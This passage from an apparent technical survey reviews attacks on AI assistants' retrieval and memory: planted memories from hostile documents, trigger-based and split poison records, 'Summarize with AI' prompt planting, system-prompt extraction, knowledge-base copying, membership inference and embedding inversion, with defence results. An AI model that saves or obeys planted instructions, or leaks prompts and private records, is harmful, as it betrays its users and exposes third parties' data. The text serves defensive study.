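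The documents containing the answer all came from Wikipedia, which few companies would consider a dangerous source. Every model gave far more harmful information when it had these documents, including Phi and Llama, the two that gave the least without documents. Neither study covers the strongest current models. The most capable models An and colleagues tested were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the later study left out commercial models because its questions would have broken the providers' terms of use.

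Safety tests of a model without retrieval can also overstate the risk. An and colleagues found that prompts that had overcome a model's safety training when it had no documents failed once retrieval was on. The attacks improved when they optimised the prompts for a particular set of documents, but rewording a prompt can also change which documents the search returns. A company that wants to know how its assistant handles harmful requests has to test it with its own document collection and search software.

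## Attacks through persistent memory

Deleting a planted ticket does not delete what the assistant has already saved from it. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise a troubleshooting guide she found online. Text hidden in the guide leads the assistant to save a note that she prefers a particular website for managing her passwords. She never opens the guide again, but when she asks about a forgotten password a month later, the assistant recommends the site as if she had chosen it.

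The note may also influence the model more than the web page it came from, because a model can treat a web page as untrusted text, while a stored memory looks like something already learned about the user. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from.

Pulipaka and colleagues call this sleeper memory poisoning and divide it into three stages. The system has to save the false memory, a later conversation has to retrieve it, and the model has to use it:

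P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(used, given retrieved)

A planted document must also pass the last two stages, retrieval and use. An attack through memory has the additional step of getting the text written to memory, but the attacker has to succeed at this only once. After that, each new conversation is another chance for the text to be retrieved and used, without the attacker doing anything more.

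### Getting a false memory saved

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the writing stage with 700 pairs, each made up of an ordinary document, such as a news article or legal filing, and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. In the other 200, it was an instruction meant to change what an agent does, such as where it sends files. The attacker could not see the system prompt or existing memories and could act only through the document.

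An automated search produced a single attack template that worked with many documents and many false memories. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the saved memory meant what the attacker intended. The table shows how often attempts succeeded when the answering model saved memories with a tool and when a separate memory manager saved them.

| Model | False preference, saved by the model | False preference, saved by a manager | Agent instruction, saved by the model | Agent instruction, saved by a manager |
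|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

The manager in this test read only the user's question and the model's reply, not the document, so the attack had to get the false memory into the reply first. This explains the lower rates. The rates also depended on which model was the manager. Of five small models given the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory in 24% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 64%.

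A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. An older attack, which hid the false preference in an invented user review, worked less than 5% of the time on the two GPT models when they saved memories themselves, but 62–79% of the time on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek. The GPT models were the most vulnerable to the newer attack. The software around the model also matters, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and the memory tool in the formats that Claude or Gemini uses.

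Users seldom learn that a document contained hidden instructions to change their assistant's memory. When attackers tried to plant a preference and the model saved nothing, Claude openly refused 42% of the time, while GPT-5.5 did so in two of 478 cases. GPT-5.5 nearly always answered the user's question without mentioning the hidden text. This protects users in the current conversation but gives them no reason to distrust the document.

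The researchers also tried the attack by hand on live chat products. It planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. The researchers chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded in the main test, so the results confirm that real products had the weakness but don't show how often the attack would succeed in general. Claude's 24 of 25, for example, is far above its rates in the table.

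### Four routes into the store

A memory can also reach the store without any command to save it. Dash and colleagues distinguish four routes:

- **An explicit instruction.** The agent reads text that tells it to remember something.
- **A standing rule.** The system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems useful, and the agent judges that a piece of text qualifies.
- **Compaction.** The software summarises a long session, and the summary goes into memory.
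- **Learning from experience.** The agent turns a finished task into a written procedure for similar tasks.

They built 3,240 test cases and ran them on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. After each case they checked the memory store, then began a new session with a related request. The "used later" columns count only the cases where the agent had saved the false memory.

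| What the attacker supplies | Route | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used later | Hermes: saved | Hermes: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to save | Instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | Instruction | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated many times | Compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
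| A plausible false fact | Standing rule | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| A false record of a past success | Standing rule | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A task with a harmful step in it | Experience | Not supported | Not supported | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The chance that an attack both enters the memory store and affects the next related session is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, with the same language model in both. These figures come from multiplying the two figures in each row and averaging the products. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memories into the system prompt at the start of every session, which helps it remember its user but also helps an attacker. OpenClaw looks in its memory only when the model decides to search.

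Repeating a false claim works because a summarising model treats repetition as a sign of importance. At the help desk, a false statement repeated in several tickets might survive compaction while a detail the employee mentioned once does not. Ignoring planted instructions may not protect a model from a plausible false fact, such as the fraudster's phone number in the planted ticket, because the fact contains no instruction.

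These rates come from a single model. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers pasted the hostile text into the request and labeled it as outside data, instead of having the agent fetch it. A deployed agent might respond differently to text it fetches itself.

### Retrieval and use

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages by placing false memories among harmless ones and starting new conversations without the original document. Half of the new requests were on a topic related to the false memory. A separate language model chose which memories to pass on.

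The model that selects memories chose the false one for 90–98% of related requests. For unrelated requests, it chose false preferences 3–8% of the time and agent instructions 13–18% of the time. A false memory looks relevant to the requests where it can do the most damage, so a model that selects memories does little to keep it out of them.

An embedding search that chose the top five from a store of 40 to 60 memories returned false preferences for only 3–6% of unrelated requests, but this rose to 34–44% when it chose 15. It returned agent instructions for at least 98% of unrelated requests even when it chose only five. An instruction for an agent resembles almost any request to an agent, so their embeddings are close whatever the topic. Assistants that put every memory into the context window have no retrieval stage, so P(retrieved) is 1.

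How often the model then used the false memory depended on the kind of task. In ordinary conversations on a related topic, the rate ranged from 42% for GPT-5.4 to 85% for DeepSeek. In agent tasks, where "use" means the agent carried out or attempted the attacker's action, it ranged from 60% for Claude to 89% for Gemini. The paper's introduction calls this 60–89% a retrieval rate, but its results show it is the rate of use after retrieval. With unrelated requests, models used the false memory in at most 6% of conversations and 17% of agent tasks.

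The researchers think this happens because false memories look like useful context. Models often treated an invented health condition or financial situation as a real constraint and adjusted their advice to fit it, which would be good personalization if the memory were true.

Claude's results show why the stages need separate tests. It saved only 6.5% of the agent instructions, but acted on 60% of them once they were in its context. Its protection is mostly at the writing stage, so it would be much less likely to resist a false memory that got in by another route. Instructions to steal data show a similar pattern in all six models. They were among the hardest to get saved, but once they were in memory, agents carried them out more often than instructions in the other three categories of harmful action.

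Agents acting as customer support assistants, this test's direct counterpart to the help desk, carried out the attacker's goal in 23 of 54 trials, counting related and unrelated requests together. Agents administering servers did so in 27 of 30.

Multiplying the main figures for GPT-5.5 gives the chance that an attempted false preference affects one later conversation on a related topic:

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 = 0.496

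The paper also followed the same cases through all three stages, using a subset of 100 goals for this condition. There the result was

1.00 × 0.95 × 0.611 = 0.58

The two samples differ, and the 54% figure for use has a margin of error of ten percentage points, so 50% and 58% are compatible. Across the five models tested this way, false preferences succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations. Agent instructions succeeded 60% to 66% of the time in four of the models and 3% of the time in Claude. When the request was unrelated, false preferences succeeded at most 1% of the time and agent instructions at most 5%.

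These are rates for one later conversation, and a memory can last for many. If W is the chance of writing, R of retrieval and U of use, and if the later conversations are independent, then

P(at least one success in k conversations) = W × (1 − (1 − R × U)ᵏ)

With the first set of figures for GPT-5.5, the chance rises to 87% over three conversations on a related topic. The true figure would be lower, because a model that ignores a memory once is probably more likely to ignore it again. All of these calculations also assume that the user has given the assistant a poisoned document, and none of the studies measures how often that happens.

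### From one session to sixty

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed agents through sequences of 3 to 60 sessions, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues tested one later session at a time. The 155 sequences in *MemoryDojo* consist of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Hostile text appears once, in a tool's output, and the agent then continues with ordinary tasks while its memory system saves each session. The harmful actions include sending an unwanted email and transferring $10 to the attacker's account.

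They measured what happens to the hostile text, or poison, along the way:

- **Insertion** means that the store contains the poison after the session in which it appeared, whether word for word, reworded or in part.
- **Retrieval** is the share of later tasks for which the memory system returns it.
- **Persistence** means that a later session retrieves a record from the original write.
- **Propagation** means that a later session retrieves a copy, which the system made when it saved or rewrote other memories.
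- **Reach** is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The researchers also report the share of whole sequences in which this happens at least once.

They tested five memory systems, first with plain attack text and then with text that another model had refined for each system. The table covers sequences that stay within one kind of work, with the agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. All columns except the last are for the refined text.

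| Memory system | Inserted | Retrieved | Reach, later tasks | Reach, whole sequences | Reach, later tasks, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% | 21.0% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 15.3% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% | 20.4% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% | 7.8% |

Graphiti saved all the poisoned text but retrieved less than a third of it. It stores each session in full, but its search returns only the facts it has extracted into its relation graph. In one inspected banking sequence, the store contained the poisoned text word for word, but the facts returned for the query did not include it. Mem0 lost some of the poisoned text when saving, because it saves only extracted facts. With plain attack text, Mem0's store contained nothing recognisable from the attack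 in 39% of the sequences.

Memory systems that kept the original words tended to do better in the recall tests. In the attacks, the two systems that return the most original text, A-MEM and Memora, retrieved the poisoned content most often. A developer who switches systems to improve recall may therefore also make attacks easier.

Retrieval doesn't settle whether the agent obeys. In this test, reach across later tasks equals the retrieval rate multiplied by the share of those retrievals that the agent acted on. For Letta, the two versions of the attack give

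plain text: 0.649 × 0.236 = 0.153

refined text: 0.722 × 0.641 = 0.463

Refining the text barely changed how often Letta retrieved it, but nearly tripled how often the agent acted on it. The refined text had less effect on some other models. For example, GPT-5.4 mini with Letta retrieved the poisoned text for 82% of later tasks but carried out the attack in only 5%. Graphiti had the lowest reach with all four models the researchers tried.

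With the refined text, the agent carried out the attack more often in later tasks than in the sessions where it first read the text. This happened in all five memory systems. With Mem0, for example, the rate was 10% in the first sessions and 21% in later tasks. With the plain text, the later rate was lower in all five systems. A developer who tests for prompt injection in a single session could therefore conclude that an attack had mostly failed when it had only been delayed.

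Deleting the original record may not end the attack either. When an agent acts on a poisoned record, the software saves that session too, and the new record can repeat the instruction. With A-MEM and the refined text, 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned records retrieved at least one of these copies. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching records may make the instruction look like an established practice.

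### When memory already holds ordinary history

The agents in these sequences began with an empty memory, but most users who open a hostile document will have been using their assistant for some time. Yang and colleagues therefore reran 31 of the sequences after filling the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations, or some 500 messages. Each sequence mixed all four kinds of work.

| Memory system | Inserted | Retrieved | Reach, later tasks | Reach, whole sequences |
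|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The history explains only part of the drop from the previous table. These sequences also switch between kinds of work, and an attack designed for banking tasks has less effect on travel bookings. Comparing the same mixed sequences with and without the history isolates its effect. The history reduced the share of later tasks in which Letta's agents carried out the attack from about 15% to zero. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, perhaps because existing memories influence what it promotes to the small core that is always in context.

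For A-MEM and Memora, retrieval of poisoned memories also fell sharply, but the share of retrieved poison that agents acted on stayed just above 10%. Ordinary memories therefore seem to protect the user by displacing poisoned ones from the search results, without making the model less likely to act on those it still retrieves.

Memora's agents carried out the attack in only 5.3% of later tasks, but because a sequence has about 21 later tasks on average, they did so at least once in 45% of sequences. If the attacks had occurred independently, about 59% of sequences of these lengths would have contained at least one. The attacks must therefore have clustered, affecting some users repeatedly and others not at all.

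A much smaller study, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), found an even steeper drop. It tested MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025 and that works when many users share one memory. The attacker needs no hostile document and only sends messages to the assistant. In the study, the assistant answers questions about hospital records and uses earlier questions and answers from all staff as examples. The attacker's messages try to create a false link between two patients, so that a doctor who asks about one receives the other's data.

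According to Sunil and colleagues, MINJA's original evaluation reported that more than 95% of attempts entered the memory and more than 70% succeeded on most datasets. They obtained similar but somewhat lower success rates with an empty memory, then added six ordinary records to it, two of them about the targeted patient.

| Model | Empty memory, 3 records retrieved | Six ordinary records, 3 retrieved | Six ordinary records, 10 retrieved |
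|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 7% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 0% | 27% |

Sending four attack messages instead of two made little difference, but retrieving more records did. Six ordinary records and four attack messages come to ten, so in the last column the agent was probably reading nearly its whole memory. Even then, the attack succeeded less often than with an empty memory, which suggests that correct examples also influence the answer directly.

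Sunil and colleagues' test is too narrow to establish their claim that a hospital's real system, with far more records, would be much harder to attack. It covers one pair of patients, one question and two models from 2024. The agent also finds records by comparing their spelling, which gives an ordinary record with the right patient's number an advantage it might not have in an embedding search. Memora's result also shows that dozens of ordinary conversations aren't always enough to stop an attack.

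This attack matters at the help desk only if employees share a memory. If each employee has a separate memory, someone who sends the assistant misleading messages can corrupt only their own. If the memory is shared, one employee's false note about a reset procedure could affect everyone.

### Memories that look harmless

Most of the attacks so far plant one record that states the attacker's goal. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) also tested attacks in which no single record looks dangerous. Some split the false information across several records that each read like an ordinary fact, and the harm appears only when the model combines them. Others plant a record that has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as preparing a monthly report.

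The tests covered 1,227 cases on ten models and three kinds of memory store. Without defences, the attacks changed the models' behaviour as intended in 63% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 55% for GPT-4o to 67% for the newer GPT-5. The same models completed 94% of the tasks correctly when nobody had tampered with their memory.

| Type of attack | Average success without defences |
|---|---|
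| One openly harmful record | 45.4% |
| Several records that do harm together | 51.7% |
| A record that waits for a trigger | 76.7% |

The split attacks are at a disadvantage because the search usually has to return all the pieces at once. A record activated by a trigger needs only one retrieval, and the test question describes exactly the situation it was written for. That may explain why it succeeds more often and why it can go unnoticed until it is triggered.

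To check that the planted memories caused the harmful answers, Gao and colleagues removed the memories and ran the same questions again. Between 89% and 96% of those answers then became correct, depending on the type of attack. A store that keeps whole pieces of text was the most vulnerable and one that breaks text into separate facts was the least, which agrees with the results for Graphiti and Mem0. Attacks that arrived through tool results or messages from other agents succeeded more often than those in the user's messages.

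The 63% comes from cases that human reviewers selected partly for whether a memory system could store the false information, and each test then asked the question that should elicit it. An attacker who plants a memory in someone else's assistant can't be sure that such a question will come up, so the figure is not an estimate of everyday risk.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to influence assistants' memories for commercial gain. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some websites were hiding instructions in their "Summarize with AI" buttons, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Its researchers found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, according to TechNadu's *Poisoning of AI Buttons for Recommendations Rise as Attackers Hide Instructions*.

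The buttons use links that open an assistant with a message already filled in. Microsoft lists link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. A visitor who clicks expects a summary of the page, but the message can also contain an instruction to remember the company as a source to recommend. If a help desk employee used such a button on a software supplier's website, the assistant might later favour that supplier's products when she asked for advice.

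This differs from the document attacks because the hostile text arrives in the user's own message, and the assistant is supposed to follow the user's instructions. A model that ignored every command in a web page could still follow this one. The success rates for hidden text in documents therefore don't apply to these buttons. A user's best chance of noticing the attack is to read the message before sending it, if the assistant doesn't send it automatically.

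Microsoft has strong evidence that companies attempted these attacks, but weaker evidence that the attacks did harm. Its count of prompts doesn't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether a saved preference changed what anyone bought. The companies appear to have been trying to advertise, which is less serious than the theft and sabotage in the laboratory tests, though a biased recommendation about medicine or money could still do real damage.

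Security researchers have also attacked commercial products. Dash and colleagues cite cases involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, a service on which companies build agents. In the Bedrock case, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described in October 2025 how hidden instructions could alter an agent's long-term memory. These demonstrations show that the attack is possible on products people use, but they involve no victims and can't show how often criminals try it.

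## What the layers can leak

A model can repeat anything in its context window. The help-desk request contains the developers' instructions, text from other people's support tickets and an employee's personal details, so anyone who can get the model to repeat its input can read them. Data can also leak through other parts of the system, for example if someone steals a database or a bug loads the wrong person's memories.

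### System prompts

An attacker needs only an ordinary chat window to extract a system prompt. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an automated agent question four models whose system prompts the researchers knew. They then compared the embeddings of the recovered text and the real prompt on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | No request for secrecy | Told not to reveal the prompt |
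|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These scores measure the similarity of embeddings, not the share of the prompt that leaked. Texts on the same subject get similar embeddings, so even a loose description of a prompt can score well. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly some similarity measures can mislead. In its example, the real instruction tells an agent to access a user's calendar, but a "recovered" version that tells it to refuse scores 97 out of 100 on one common measure.

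Zheng and colleagues also report success on all 41 commercial models they tried, but they defined success as repeated attempts producing similar text, whether or not it was right. Eleven of the models named the wrong company as their developer, and 68% of the recovered prompts contained little beyond a basic identity and generic guidelines. Some of these models may have had no hidden prompt. The evidence is better for products whose real prompts are public, where the recovered text scored 0.89 for Grok and 0.87 for Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool. The researchers obtained the 6,973-token prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, simply by asking for it.

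Long system prompts are harder for attackers to recover. When Li and colleagues ran an older attack on 150 prompts, its accuracy fell as the prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. Accuracy also fell when the attacker could see only the software's final answer. Their own attack rebuilds the prompt section by section. On GPT-4o and six agents, it produced text about 12% closer to the original than earlier attacks did.

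OpenAI tests whether a user can extract a secret that the system prompt tells the model to protect. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-main, the faster of OpenAI's two main models, got worse on the pair of tests that includes this one.

Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat a system prompt as configuration that users may recover, not as secure storage. Leaking the help desk's prompt does little harm if it contains only the tone and permitted topics, but exposes every ticket if it contains the password to the ticket database. The password belongs in the program that queries the database, because the model can call that program without reading the password.

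Access rules don't belong in the system prompt. If the prompt contains a rule to show salary records only to managers, the model has to infer from the conversation who is a manager, whereas ordinary software can check which account the user logged in with. Anyone who extracts the prompt also learns that they should claim to be a manager to get the records.

### Copying out the knowledge base

To extract a document through questions, an attacker has to get the search to return it and the model to copy it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, tested this attack on 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. The attacker could only send questions, and the system retrieved two documents for each. With GPT-3.5 and the Enron emails, 116 of 250 questions made the model copy at least 20 tokens word for word. Another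 250 questions, aimed at contact details, produced 205 pieces of personal information.

Newer models leak too. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks with 200 questions each. The attacker knew only the general subject of the collection. The table shows the most successful attack for each model and collection.

| Model | Enron emails | Financial questions and answers | Medical texts |
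|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.3% | 66.8% | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.2% | 66.1% | 43.8% |
| o4-mini | 73.7% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65.3% | 59.2% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 57.5% | 39.2% |

The percentages are shares of the most that the attacker could have obtained, not of the whole collection:

leakage = different chunks leaked / (chunks retrieved per question × questions)

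The help desk retrieves five chunks per question, so 200 questions could expose at most 1,000 chunks. At a rate of 88.3%, the attacker would get 883, or 4.4% of a collection of 20,000. The attacker could then continue with more questions.

Zhang and colleagues found that leakage is roughly how much new text the questions retrieve multiplied by how often the model copies it. The attack that reached 88.3% on Gemini reached only 6.8% on DeepSeek with the same emails. It still retrieved a wide range of emails but made DeepSeek copy them for only 12% of questions, compared with 100% for Gemini. The 64.4% in the table came from a different attack. A company that tries only one attack could therefore wrongly conclude that its model is safe.

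Models that scored higher on an instruction-following test tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation (0.58). Rewriting questions before the search made poisoning harder, but it made this attack easier because it helped badly designed questions retrieve more of the collection.

### Two employees, one question

Many companies restrict some files to certain teams, and a search index that ignores those restrictions can reveal the files to someone who asks an innocent question. Copying out a document is harmless if the user is already allowed to read it.

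Suppose Priya, who works in security, and Tom, who works in sales, both ask the help desk assistant why the guest network was down on Monday. The best match is the security team's incident report, which names the employee whose stolen password an intruder used. The second-best match is a short notice that the company sent to all staff. Priya has permission to open both files. The file server would block Tom from opening the report, but the assistant summarises it for him, including his colleague's name.

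This can happen because the program that builds the index usually has an account that can open every file. It copies the text into chunks, and unless the developers copy the permissions too, the search has only similarity to go on. The fault and its repair look like this:

without permissions: R(q) = the k best matches in D

with permissions: R(q, u) = the k best matches in {d ∈ D : u may read d}

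Here q is the question, u the user, D the collection and d a chunk. The second search gives Tom the staff notice and four other chunks he is allowed to read. Removing forbidden chunks after the search has picked its top five would also protect the report, but it could leave Tom with too little text for a good answer. The index also has to reflect changes in permissions, or someone who leaves the security team will still be able to search its reports.

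Natanzi and Tang point out that a user can retrieve forbidden documents even when the model is safe, so a better model doesn't fix this. Mixing unrelated material in one index adds to the risk. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (2025) found that a narrow question can bring back irrelevant text from another subject area. Permission checks don't fully prevent leaks, as EchoLeak showed when an outsider's instructions ran with the victim's own access.

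### Finding out whether a document is there

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a given document is in the collection. A document's presence alone can reveal private information. For example, if a clinic's collection contains a person's record, that person is probably a patient. Membership inference works because a system tends to answer more accurately and consistently when it has the relevant document, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

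*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025) describes an attack that tests whether a retrieval system has stored a particular document. The attacker asks 30 ordinary-sounding questions that the system can answer only if it has the document. The attacker must know what the document says but needs no special access, and the test costs less than two cents per document. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack correctly identified about twice as many stored documents as earlier attacks.

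Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a serious limitation for an attacker who checks many documents. Suppose someone tests 1,000 documents, of which ten are in the collection, and the attack finds all ten. It will also wrongly flag about 1% of the other 990, so the share of flagged documents that are really there is

10 / (10 + 9.9) = 0.50

The attack is more useful to someone who already has a strong suspicion about one document, such as a journalist who wants to confirm that a leaked memo is genuine.

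### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker can often turn an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a piece of text, back into text. According to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), the attacker needs the embeddings and, for most methods, access to the model that produced them. Ordinary chatbot users can't see the embeddings. *ALGEN* (2025) lists three ways to get them: misusing a programming interface that returns embeddings, breaking into the connection between an agent and its database, or having an insider expose the database.

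In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested the vec2text attack on three embedding models, using 800 short texts in each of five categories. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small was the most vulnerable in every category. The attack recovered 47.4% of the health-related texts and 24.5% of the general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

The tested texts were 60 to 80 characters long. The help desk's chunks are about 2,000 characters long, so probably far fewer of them would come back word for word. Saved memories are much closer to the tested length. For example, "Takes insulin and works from home on Fridays" has 44 characters.

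An attacker may not need to recover a text's exact words to learn sensitive information from its embedding. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) introduced a method that doesn't require training a new attack for each embedding model. On Enron emails, it recovered sensitive information at a rate above 80% for every embedding model tested. This rate doesn't require an exact match, so it isn't comparable with the 47.4%.

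A thief who steals the help desk's whole database does not need to invert the embeddings, because the database stores the original chunks next to them. Inversion matters more when a company keeps the text in-house and sends only the embeddings to an outside provider, believing they are anonymous.

### Personal facts in memory

Personal details can leak from memory to another user, to an outside tool, or into a message where they don't belong.

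Private information leaks between users most easily when everyone shares one memory. Some agents save past requests and reuse them as examples. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) found that an attacker could extract private information from these records just by sending the agent messages. Commercial systems normally prevent this by tying each person's memories to a user identifier. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a malicious tool can still collect those memories, because agents often include remembered details in the data they send to tools.

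Keeping users' data separate also depends on the software looking up the right account. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug in an open-source library showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later said the same bug might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. ChatGPT had no persistent memory at the time, but a similar bug today could put one person's memories into another's conversation. This could happen without an attacker, and the model can't detect the mistake if the memories look normal.

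The third kind of leak can happen even when everything works as designed. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) analyses it using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that the use of information should follow the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. An employee might tell the help desk assistant about an eye condition so that it recommends a suitable monitor. If the assistant later mentions the condition in an email it drafts to her colleague, it breaks those norms, even though it took the fact from her own account. European data protection law partly addresses this problem by restricting the use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one.

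Retrieving only relevant memories doesn't prevent such leaks, because the eye condition is relevant to an email about monitors. The system also has to keep track of who may learn each fact. *MemArena* (2026) argues that a model must know who is asking and whose information is involved, which may be a colleague's if the employee has talked about one. Further training can make such leaks more likely, since a model tuned to be more helpful may volunteer more. In an example from *Privacy Collapse*, such a model mentions an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

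### What users can view, delete or switch off

When OpenAI introduced memory in February 2024, it let ChatGPT users read their saved memories, delete them one at a time or all at once, and turn memory off. Deleting a conversation did not delete the memories saved from it, so a user who wanted to remove a fact had to delete both. In April 2025, OpenAI added a separate setting that controls whether ChatGPT draws on past conversations. Temporary chats do not use existing memories or create new ones.

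Anthropic's 2025 memory feature shows users an editable summary of what Claude remembers. It also has incognito chats, which stay out of memory, and keeps a separate memory for each project. Separate projects can help keep a fact in the setting where the user shared it, but only if the user sets up a different project for each setting. None of these controls can take back a detail that the assistant has already put into an email or sent to a tool.

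### Leaks from the model's training data

Retrieval may reduce leaks of a model's training data, but the model can then leak the retrieved documents. Models memorise some of their training data, and an attacker can sometimes get them to repeat it. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model whose training data included the Enron emails. Without retrieval, 5,000 prompts extracted 245 email addresses. When the system added passages from Wikipedia, the same prompts extracted two. When it retrieved from a different collection of emails, the model revealed 20 addresses and 65 phone numbers from that collection.

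Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, tested whether the benefit persists in ten-turn conversations. They used three larger models trained on the same emails and again retrieved passages from Wikipedia. They counted a real address or phone number as leaked only if it was absent from the model's input, because 29% to 53% of the apparent leaks in their main experiment could have been copied from the input. The table shows the average number of leaked details per conversation.

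| Model | History cleared each turn: no retrieval | History cleared each turn: retrieval | Full history: no retrieval | Full history: retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.68 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| Pythia 12B | 1.87 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 1.16 |

Retrieval still reduced leakage in every model, by 74–83% when the software cleared the conversation history but by only 26–38% when it kept the history, as a normal chatbot does. Keeping even one previous turn raised leakage to about the same level as keeping all of them.

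The relevance of the passages mattered little. With the history cleared, random Wikipedia passages produced at least 91% of the reduction, which suggests that adding almost any text makes these models less likely to continue a memorised email. With the full history, random passages produced 47–78% of the reduction, but those results were too noisy to separate the effect of adding text from the effect of what the text said.

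Some of the leaked addresses may have been guesses, because many Enron addresses consist of a first and last name. When Khaderi and colleagues removed every address that the model could have built from names in its input or reply, keeping the history still multiplied leakage by 3.6 to 4.4 in the systems with retrieval.

Both training-data studies used only old base models, chosen because their training data is public. Chat tuning may make current assistants more or less likely to output memorised details, so the percentages may not apply to them. A help desk that uses a commercial model also gains little from this protection, because its private tickets are normally in the retrieval collection, not in the model's training data.

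## How well defences work and what they cost

A company can try to block a hostile support ticket when it is stored or when a search returns it, word the prompt or train the model to resist it, or limit what the assistant can do after reading it. Every defence has a drawback, and may reject harmless documents, slow the answer, raise the cost or stop the assistant from doing useful work.

A defence's measured success also depends on the attacker. Many researchers test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks that were not designed to beat it. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack after seeing each result. For some defences, measured success differs by more than 90 percentage points between the two kinds of test.

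### Checks before storage

In a write-time check, the agent proposes a memory, a second program or model judges whether it is plausible and consistent, and the software stores the memory only if it passes. Gao and colleagues tested 12 defences on their MemPoison cases. For five of them, the table shows how often attacks still succeeded and how often the models answered correctly when there was no attack.

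| Defence | All attacks | One harmful record | Several records together | Record with a trigger | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before saving | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model as judge before saving | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
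| Filter for improbable text | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Combined defence | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

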